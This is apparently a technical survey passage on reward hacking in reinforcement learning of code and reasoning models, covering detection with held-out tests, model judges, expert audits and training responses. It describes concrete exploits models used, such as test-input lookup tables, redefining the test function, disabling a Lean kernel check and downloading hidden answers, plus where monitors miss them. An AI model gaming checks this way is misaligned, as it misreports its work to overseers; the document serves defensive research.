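Zhang tested how a weak set of reward tests affects training. The study was preregistered, so the main hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. Five runs were rewarded by the original tests and five by the much larger set of extra tests, with everything else kept the same. Zhang repeated the procedure with two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families.

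The Qwen runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those with the extra tests. Zhang then scored both groups with the extra tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on. The models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), well within the preregistered maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points. Both groups had also improved on the original model, so the small difference doesn't mean that training failed in both.

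The weak tests therefore inflated the reward but did little measurable damage to the model's ability. This result is reassuring only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. Five runs per group are also too few to reliably detect a true difference of less than 1.5 points. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems with weak original tests, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, but the DeepSeek models scored 1.39 points lower, so it's unclear whether the damage is concentrated on those problems.

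The share of accepted answers that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout the Qwen runs. (Zhang once gives the figure as 8.82% of rewarded answers, but this seems to be the share of all answers.) Training the other two models for twice as long revealed no increase either. This is fairly good evidence that the share didn't grow for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

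Zhang could also predict which exercises would let faulty answers pass. Before training, the model wrote 16 answers to each exercise. An exercise's "leakiness" was the share of its accepted answers (those that passed the original tests) that failed the extra tests. Leakiness closely tracked the same share during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. On the 77 exercises with some leakiness, 45.9% of the answers accepted during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

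This takes little compute to run before training, and it shows which reward tests to repair first. About half of the disagreements came from 18 exercises. But 16 answers can miss rare errors, and answers from training later exposed weaknesses in 74 exercises that had seemed sound.

### Faults in the held-out tests

Not all of that 15% was wrong code. Zhang used written rules approved by a human to classify all 2,821 answers from the Qwen runs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 1,342 (47.57%) were confirmed as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in relatively few exercises. The figures for the DeepSeek and Llama models were 45.37% and 62.78%, though the Llama answers were reviewed less thoroughly.

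Most of the remaining answers had failed for one of these reasons:

- the extra test rejected correct code;
- the test used an input that the task didn't allow;
- the test expected a convention that the task hadn't stated;
- the program ran into a time or memory limit.

About 7% of accepted answers were confirmed errors, roughly half the raw disagreement rate. The estimated share of disagreements that were real errors fell during the review, from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, as Zhang recognised more faults in the tests. If the final share applied to the example above, about 43 of the 90 answers would be real errors.

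Comparing the gap before and after training removes only some of these false alarms. Suppose the held-out tests wrongly reject 5% of correct answers. If training raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, the false alarms rise from 2% to 3% of all answers, so the model's improvement widens the gap by one percentage point.

### Renaming the objects

Some held-out checks avoid most of these faults because they follow from the logic of the task. Helff and colleagues use one called isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks the answer a model has already given against a version of the task in which every object has a new name.

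In the train puzzles described earlier, the test might rename trains 0 and 1 as t1 and t2 without changing their colours or directions. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of labels fails because it uses the old train names. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, divided into four levels of difficulty. The last column shows how often the model found a genuine rule at the hardest level.

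| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Genuine rules, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

The most striking case is GPT-5 nano, which took shortcuts in 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. A checker that used only the original labels would have scored it at about 77% instead of 3%. Some shortcuts would also fool a hurried reader. For example, GPT-5 once wrote a list of individual cars in the form of a general rule.

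Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classify as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, but neither did two of the Olmo models trained with it. The classification of OpenAI's models is also an assumption. Two training runs of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, which differed only in the verifier, provide better evidence. The gap between the original and renamed checks reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale after 500 steps when the original check was the reward, but stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward.

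The method should produce very few false alarms, because a genuine rule doesn't depend on what the objects are called. But it detects only answers that rely on names. A model could instead list a detailed description of each eastbound train, and that answer would still pass after the renaming even though it is hardly a general rule.

A similar test works for some code. In the second-largest-value example, adding 100 to every number should add 100 to the result. Solution C, the lookup table, crashes because it has no entry for 103. Solution B still passes, because the shifted lists contain no repeated numbers either.

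### How often real test suites accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks that involve repairing whole projects accept a wrong answer. A language model acting as an attacker received the issue, the tests and part of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

Zhang cites an early version of this audit, in which a wrong patch passed on 25–28.5% of tasks. Rajan later lowered the figure for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks reviewed by engineers, from 28.6% to 22.4% of 49 tasks, because on three of them the only "wrong" patches that passed were the correct fix. On R2E-Gym, another collection of tasks, a wrong patch passed on between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks.

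The revised audit ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and looked for differences. The result depends heavily on the attacker and on which differences count:

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

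The last row is probably closest to training, where a model doesn't normally see the reference. The last column is a fairer measure of error, because two correct patches can behave differently in cases the issue doesn't cover.

These rates are for deliberate attacks. Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding model. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case the issue described. A language model then classified 6.9% as wrong fixes, and a review by another model gave a plausible range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No human labelled these cases. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

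Definitions matter even more on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong and described this as a lower bound. *TestJack*, which writes new tests for each passing answer, rejected 43.5% of the passes it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and runs, but their results differ too much to treat either figure as the share of passes that were hacked.

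### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict, which is a particular problem if a developer uses them as the held-out check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from that benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

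In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

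The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It chose ones that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, which would naturally include many with bad tests. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the unaudited problems.

Overly strict tests can favour a model that has memorised the answer. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally good solution from a model without that memory would probably have failed the tests and added to that model's held-out gap.

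OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Software agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken ones (27.4% of all tasks), while engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some faults made correct fixes fail, and others let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

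Repairing the tests helps but doesn't remove every exploit. Although the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later spent 404 engineering hours on a second version, Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One exploit was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Checking the held-out checks

A developer can catch many faulty tests by running them on the reference solution. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. The developer should also run each new test on a known wrong answer, because some tests accept both the correct fix and the wrong answer. Asking a language model whether a test blocks an exploit does not replace running the test, since only 31 of the 61 such claims that Rajan could check this way were right.

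A test can pass both checks and still be unfair. The test that imports `get_annotation` accepts the reference solution because it defines a function with that name. Running the test on several correct solutions by different programmers would be more likely to expose the problem. For Lean proofs, a stricter proof checker can serve as the held-out check, though it can't detect a badly translated statement.

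### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

Long programs have more ways to pass one set of tests and fail the other. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

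Almost every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, depending on the search method that guided its revisions. Gaps were generally larger on bigger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000 lines. Task size explains only about a fifth of the variation, though.

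Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Their examples include a clear exploit, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that writes two working features and fails to connect them properly may just have left the job incomplete, which is common in large projects. The hidden tests also differ in kind from the visible ones, so some gap is likely even without an exploit.

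A second set of hidden tests could help separate these cases. It would check one feature at a time, like the visible tests, but with new inputs. The lookup table would fail these tests, while a program that implements the features but connects them poorly would mostly pass.

### The newly accepted answers

The overall gap can be slow to reveal a new exploit, because it combines recent passes with many older ones. Suppose a model has passed the reward tests on 400 problems, and 20 of those answers fail the held-out checks. By the next checkpoint it has passed 40 more, and half of the new answers fail the held-out checks. The overall share of accepted answers that fail has risen only from 5% to 9%.

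Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, track this share of new passes. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, and a language model graded each answer against a list of weighted criteria. For criterion k of question i, let N be 1 if the training verifier accepts it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let J be 1 if all three stronger models on a reference panel reject it. With weights w, the measure is

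$$\text{Newly credited errors} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

Under the weak verifier, the panel rejected most of the criteria that the model was newly getting credit for by the end of training. A better verifier reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The panel can also make mistakes, but the estimate is fairly cautious because all three judges had to reject a criterion for it to count as wrong.

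For pass/fail problems, each problem would count as a single criterion, and the held-out checks would replace the panel. The level of the measure is hard to interpret by itself because even an unchanged model produces "new" passes. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next in a quarter of comparisons. A sustained rise is better evidence. Like the sudden-success signal, the measure also misses cases where the model switches to an exploit on a problem it already passes.

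### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who sees the gap growing may want to use the held-out checks to choose which checkpoint to keep, because the reward is a poor guide. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, the reward from that verifier was highest at or near the end of training, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

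Using the held-out checks would probably lead to a better choice here, but the winning checkpoint's score would no longer be a fair estimate. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each is right on half of the problems. If the developer scores each one on 1,000 separate answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The best of the 20 will then look about 3 points better than it is, on average. (Using the same problems for every checkpoint usually makes this effect smaller.)

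A larger sample removes that bias, but choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out pass rate can also favour exploits that the held-out checks miss. Suppose one checkpoint gives right answers 70% of the time and has a held-out pass rate of 70%. Another is right 60% of the time, but a further 15% of its answers use an exploit that passes both sets of tests. Its held-out pass rate is 75%, so the developer picks the worse model.

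Experiments on this are still limited. One of the three search methods in *SpecBench* always kept the version of the program with the best visible score. It produced the largest gap of the three for OpenAI's Codex, but did better than the tree search for another agent. Zhang cites an experiment by Zhou in which selecting the best of several answers, without any training, inflated a language model judge's scores.

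As a precaution, developers usually keep another set of checks that they don't use to choose checkpoints, adjust the training or decide when to stop. A developer working with MBPP could use half of the roughly 105 extra tests per exercise to choose a checkpoint and save the rest for a final measurement. But a program generated all of these tests, so both halves probably miss many of the same errors.

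## Which accepted outputs should an expert read?

Tests can't settle every case, so someone who knows the task has to read some of the answers. But a training run can produce tens of thousands of accepted answers, and an expert has time for perhaps a few hundred. A common approach is to have a language model judge read them all first and pass on the ones that look suspicious. Published measurements of how well these judges work vary widely.

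### Three detectors on the same programs

*EvilGenie* compares a model judge with held-out tests and a check for edits to the test files. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. An agent has ten minutes per problem and works in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read and change all of these, so hard-coding and tampering are easy. The benchmark secretly holds back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

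The held-out check flags any solution that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. The judge reads the problem and the final solution, then classifies the solution as a hack, a "heuristic" or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for the rest. People then reviewed 27 cases that a detector had flagged.

Three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs. The held-out check missed three heuristic solutions that passed every test and two hard-coded solutions that failed even the visible tests. The judge found cases like these without tests, so *EvilGenie* concludes that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

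The comparison slightly understates how useful held-out tests are for protecting pass/fail training. A hack that fails the visible tests earns no reward, so it would never be among the accepted answers. On the 145 clearly specified problems, no hard-coded solution passed both the visible and held-out tests. *EvilGenie* suggests running held-out tests first to reduce the number of judge calls.

The three judges appear to have done very well. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 always agreed with the human reviewers, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The other nine problems had faulty tests or accepted only one of several valid outputs. On those, each judge made four errors, though most were debatable.

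But this record comes from only 12 hacks among 308 solutions, and only about four of those hacks were on clearly specified problems. A judge that catches all four could still have a true miss rate as high as 53% (the 95% upper bound). The reviewers also spot-checked only some of the unflagged solutions, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably not count as a miss.

### Judges on longer runs

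A contest solution is about the easiest output to judge because it is one short file. Judges did much worse on the 517 coding conversations in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, which average 26 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. A little over half contain a hack.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it read several together. The paper defines this score as the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for clean ones, though it sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. A coin flip would score about 50% on an evenly split set, and a judge that rarely flags anything can score lower. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 read one conversation at a time, every conversation it flagged was hacked, but it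 missed most of the hacks.

Reading conversations in groups of five or ten helped all the judges, probably because a hack stands out more next to ordinary work. They also did better when most of the conversations in a group had no hacks. They tended to let a hack pass if the user in the conversation had accepted the result or the agent had openly admitted the shortcut.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives the judge a harder task, naming the commands that carry out the hack in 169 agent runs. Four recent models had F1 scores between 51% and 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands on average, but only 55% of the commands it named were part of the hack. An expert could use such a list to decide where to start reading, but would also have to check commands that aren't on it, because the list can miss part of the hack.

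Access to the right records may matter more than the choice of model. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected 456 human-labeled runs from three public agent benchmarks. Detectors had to distinguish runs in which the agent used a weakness from runs in which the weakness was merely present. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time. Their own system, which also had records from the machines running the benchmark, was right 96% of the time. An independent test of their system would be welcome, but the difference is very large.

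### Can judges replace the expert?

*EvilGenie* makes the best case for relying on judges. A judge can read every answer, costs far less than an expert, and made almost no clear mistakes on short programs. If judges improve as fast as other model abilities have, expert reading might soon add little.

The main objection is that judges share blind spots with each other and with the models whose outputs they read. If so, a second judge adds little. The three best judges in the contrastive benchmark agreed with each other on 90.9% of conversations. Two judges who were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors would agree on only about 55%. Individual judges agreed with themselves 90.1% of the time across repeated runs, so asking a different company's model was about as informative as asking the same model again.

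*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, provides similar evidence. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a human-labeled set deliberately made up of mostly difficult cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in 18 of 23, which is hardly better. These figures don't measure the judges' overall accuracy, but they suggest that agreement between judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right in difficult cases, where a developer would want a second opinion.

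When exploits are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can leave experts many clean solutions to read. *EvilGenie* reports that, across all its problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of clean solutions and missed 16.7% of hacks. For METR's longer tasks, the paper cites the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If 200 of 10,000 accepted answers are exploits, a judge with that miss rate finds about 167 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 98 clean answers, so 63% of its flags are right. At 4.6%, it flags 451 clean answers, and only 27% of its flags are right.

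Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training, and that it matters more that the monitor's errors follow no pattern.

Judges are therefore good at ranking which outputs an expert should read first. The evidence doesn't support using them to skip expert review altogether, partly because only an audit can reveal how often they are wrong.

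### Building the queue

The quickest checks that give a certain verdict should come first, because they remove answers from the expert's queue. Nobody has to read an accepted answer to know that something is wrong if it is empty, uses a forbidden axiom, or "proves" a statement for which a program has found a counterexample.

Grouping the remaining answers saves even more time. A script can strip the comments, rename the variables in order of appearance and replace every constant with a placeholder, then group the programs that are now identical. This puts lookup tables of the same shape together even if their values differ, so an expert might be able to judge dozens of answers by reading one.

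Grouping similar outputs can hide errors. A loop that stops at n and one that stops at n − 1 may be grouped together because they differ only by a constant, even if only one is correct. It's safer to read a second member of each large group, and to split any group whose members get different results on the held-out checks.

The next step is to rank the accepted answers, using earlier audits to estimate how strongly each signal indicates an exploit. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are exploits, and a signal flags 60% of exploits but only 3% of honest answers. A flag then multiplies the odds of an exploit by 60/3 = 20, which raises the probability from 2% to 29%. If a second signal multiplies the odds by 5, an answer with both flags has a 67% probability of being an exploit. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent among exploits and among honest answers. Short answers are often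 fast too, so flags for "short" and "fast" together should raise the probability by less than the formula gives.

Group size should also affect the ranking. One reading is more useful for a group of 40 similar answers with a 20% chance of being exploits than for a single answer with a 67% chance, because it exposes 8 exploits on average instead of 0.67.

Some of the accepted answers an expert reads should be chosen at random, because a new kind of exploit may not trigger any of the signals.

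### Precision, recall and what a clean sample proves

For simplicity, we assume that the 200 exploits are the only errors among the same 10,000 accepted answers. Together, the signals flag 300 answers, 150 of which are exploits.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{150}{300} = 50\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are exploits, and recall is the share of all exploits that the signals flagged. An expert who reads all 300 flagged answers learns the precision exactly but nothing about recall, because the other 50 exploits are among the 9,700 unflagged answers.

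Now suppose the expert also reads 50 random unflagged answers and finds no exploit. This is the likeliest outcome, with a probability of about 77%, and it's tempting to conclude that the signals caught everything. But the calculation used earlier for 64 straight failures also gives a 95% upper bound, u, on the share of exploits among the unflagged answers:

$$(1-u)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

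As many as 5.8% of the 9,700 answers, or about 560, could therefore still be exploits. If 560 were, the signals would have caught only 150 of about 710 exploits, a recall of 21%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require reading about 300 answers without finding an exploit, and even then as many as 97 exploits could have been missed.

### Estimating the hacked share

The hacked share of the whole set needs both kinds of reading, with weights. Write N for the number of answers in a pile and r for the share of exploits in a random sample from it, with f for flagged and u for unflagged:

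$$\hat q = \frac{N_f\,r_f + N_u\,r_u}{N_f + N_u}$$

Suppose 300 accepted answers are flagged and 9,700 are not. The expert reads 100 random flagged answers and finds 50 exploits, then reads 100 random unflagged answers and finds one. The estimated total is 300 × 0.5 + 9,700 × 0.01 = 247 exploits, or about 2.5% of accepted answers. Dividing the 51 exploits found by the 200 answers read would give 25.5%, which is about ten times too high because flagged answers make up half of the answers read but only 3% of accepted answers.

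The estimate is still rough, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers. Each exploit found in the unflagged sample stands for 97 answers, so finding none would have given an estimate of 1.5%, and finding two would have given 3.4%.

The best way to divide the expert's readings therefore depends on the goal. In this example, reading a flagged answer is about 100 times as likely to turn up an exploit as reading an unflagged one, so most readings should go to flagged answers if the goal is to find exploits and repair the verifier. To learn whether the hacked share is 1% or 5%, the expert should read more unflagged answers, chosen at random.

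The weights are valid only if the expert reads random members of each pile. The top 100 flagged answers by rank will probably contain more exploits than the other 200, so a developer who reads from the top should treat those 100 as a separate pile and sample from the rest. If the expert judges a group of 40 answers by reading one of them, that reading counts for all 40.

### What the reviewer needs to see

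A correct-looking answer on its own is often not enough to judge. A useful review page contains at least the following:

| Item | What it helps the reviewer decide |
|---|---|
| The problem, as the model saw it | What a correct answer has to do |
| The submitted answer | Whether it is a real attempt at the task |
| A diff of every changed file | Whether the tests, settings or definitions changed |
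| The test log, with returned values | Which tests ran, and whether the values were right |
| Earlier attempts at the same problem | Whether the method changed when the model began to pass |
| The held-out result, with the failing input | Where the answer breaks, or whether the test is at fault |

The last item should include the input as well as the verdict, because fewer than half of the failures in Zhang's MBPP review were confirmed errors. For agents, the page should also include the commands they ran and any files they downloaded. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The submitted file passed ten tests and could not be told apart from honest work without the record of the download.

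In another example, an agent working on a Lean proof added a debugging option to its submission that switched off the kernel's check. The verifier correctly rebuilt the project from scratch, but with that option still set. A reviewer who read only the theorem and the outline of the proof could easily miss the changed setting, but a diff would show it clearly.

It also makes sense to hide the model judge's opinion until the reviewer has reached a first verdict. *BAITBENCH* collected human labels blind to compare them with the judges' verdicts. The form should also allow the answer "unclear". Only 25 of the 31 human-labelled cases in *BAITBENCH* were usable, because the human or one of the judges couldn't decide on the others.

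### Using audits to correct the update

Audits can also change the training update. Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, uses audits to supply the correctness labels missing from the training record.

Let g be the direction of the ordinary update, which raises the acceptance probability fastest. Let h be the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, which the developer estimates from answers that audits have shown to be wrong. The obvious correction is to subtract some multiple of h from the update. But correct answers and accepted errors depend on the same weights and often have a lot in common, such as the right format, so pushing down one can push down the other. The projected version removes the part of h that points along g before subtracting it:

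$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\,h_\perp, \qquad h_\perp = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or accepted errors, so if the correction reduces accepted errors, it increases correct answers by the same amount.

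A model with only two weights is enough to see this. Let g = (2, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 3. Then h⊥ = (0, 1), and the rates of change, in arbitrary units, are:

| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction: (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Subtract 3h: (−1, −3) | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Subtract 3h⊥: (2, −3) | +4 | −1 | +5 |

Subtracting h itself reduces the errors more, but acceptance falls. The projected correction reduces the errors less and gains more correct answers.

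Accepted errors fall only if the correction is strong enough:

$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 > g\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases the errors. In the example it is 2 and ‖h⊥‖² is 1, so λ has to be greater than 2. If h points exactly along g, then h⊥ is zero and no value of λ helps, because the model can't become less likely to make the errors without also becoming less likely to pass.

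The guarantee assumes exact gradients, a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and audits that cover every accepted error the model might produce. The last assumption can be relaxed, because partial audits also work as long as the direction estimated from them broadly agrees with the true h⊥. That agreement can fade as the model changes, so auditing only at the start isn't enough.

Random audits give an unbiased estimate of h, using the same kind of weighting as the hacked-share estimate. If each accepted answer has a 25% chance of an audit, each error found counts four times. The chances can differ between answers, so a developer can audit flagged answers more often, but every accepted answer needs a known chance above zero. A queue of only flagged answers doesn't meet this condition. Very small chances are also a problem, because one error with a weight of 97 could dominate the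 update.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task with the misleading hint, in the setting where ordinary GRPO ended with almost no correct answers. The model started at 30.5% correct. After 20 rounds, the averages over five runs on test prompts were:

| Correction | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
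| Subtract h | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtract h⊥ | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Subtract h | one quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Subtract h⊥ | one quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept most of the benefit of full auditing and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. Most of the benefit came from the audits. The projection didn't improve the final result, and the simpler correction ended slightly ahead, though the differences are within the variation between runs. The projection did help early on. With full auditing, correctness at round five was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, and acceptance had by then fallen below its starting level in four of the five runs without it.

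These results come from a half-billion-parameter model on an artificial task. A program with the right answers did the audits, so the labels took no expert time and were always correct, whereas experts are slow and sometimes wrong. Most of the errors probably came from one exploit, copying the hint, so a label on one answer gave information about many others. But a real training run may contain dozens of unrelated exploits.

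Keeping the number of audits low would also be harder if fewer accepted answers were hacked. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start of the experiment, so even a handful of audits was likely to include several errors. At a hacked share of 2%, 72 random audits would find one or two hacked answers. A developer would then have to audit flagged answers at a much higher rate, and the correction would depend on how accurate the flagging signals are and on what the few heavily weighted random audits happen to find.

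## How should training respond to a confirmed exploit?

Projected audit correction changes the training update, but a developer who has confirmed an exploit also has simpler options, which can be combined. For example, Meituan's researchers fixed their Lean verifier and resumed training from step 80.

| Response | Effect on the model | Effect on later detection |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the verifier | The exploit stops earning reward, but the model may keep trying it | Attempts are easy to count, because they pass the old verifier and fail the new one |
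| Score flagged answers zero | Flagged exploits count as failures, but missed ones earn full reward | Favours exploits that the detector misses |
| Drop flagged answers | Flagged exploits have no direct effect, but missed ones earn full reward | Favours exploits that the detector misses |
| Remove the problem | The model loses honest practice, and the exploit may still work elsewhere | One place fewer to see the exploit |
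| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Undoes the exploit and any honest progress since | Restores the behaviour on which the detectors' thresholds were set |

Repairing the verifier is usually the best response, because the repair applies to every later answer and nobody has to flag individual answers. But it doesn't undo what the model has learned, so the more often the model uses the exploit, the stronger the case for also returning to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 99% of rollouts and solves the problem in 20% of the rest. After the repair, only 0.2% of rollouts pass, so a group of 16 has about a 3% chance of containing a pass, and the model learns nothing from groups without one. At an earlier checkpoint that used the exploit in 5% of rollouts, the chance is about 97%.

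Returning to an earlier checkpoint without fixing the flaw will probably lead to the same exploit. Removing a problem from training makes most sense when nobody can write a reliable test for it. The developer can still run the model on that problem occasionally, without reward, to see whether the model tries the old exploit.

### Failure, missing result or success

How evaluators treat exploits can greatly change a result. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

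| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

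The same choices exist in training. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two honest passes, two exploits and four failures. The last column of this table covers a different group, whose only pass is an exploit.

| Treatment | Honest pass | Exploit | Failure | Lone exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.65 |
| Score 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Drop | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
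| Score −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −2.65 |

A score of zero discourages an exploit only if something else in the group passes. On a problem the model can't solve, it just removes the reinforcement, as dropping the exploit does. A negative score discourages the exploit in both cases, but it also discourages any honest answer that the detector wrongly flags.

The developer has to change the rewards before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, because deleting the exploits afterwards leaves each honest pass with an advantage of 1 instead of 1.41.

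### The LeetCode experiments

The most detailed comparison of these treatments, from late 2025, used Qwen3-4B and 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The harness defined `run_tests()`, ran the model's answer and then called `run_tests()`, so an answer could replace the real function by defining its own. The prompt included the function's name but didn't describe the loophole.

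A pass earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5. Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, it began hacking regularly within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of test answers. In another 14%, it gave a correct solution but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried two responses to flagged answers. One subtracted 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing, so a caught hack scored the same as a wrong answer. The other dropped the answer from the update. They flagged answers with several monitors and repeated each combination of monitor and response three times.

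With a perfect monitor, which used the real tests, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and dropping kept it at 0.9%. The researchers were surprised that both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The small rise in hacking under dropping probably came from correct answers that also replaced the tests. These weren't hacks by the experiment's definition, so they still earned reward, which reinforced the habit of replacing tests.

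Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results:

- A monitor with its accuracy artificially lowered to 90% let one of three penalty runs turn to hacking, for an average hack rate of 15%.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training. With the penalty it still prevented hacking in all three runs, but with dropping it failed in one.
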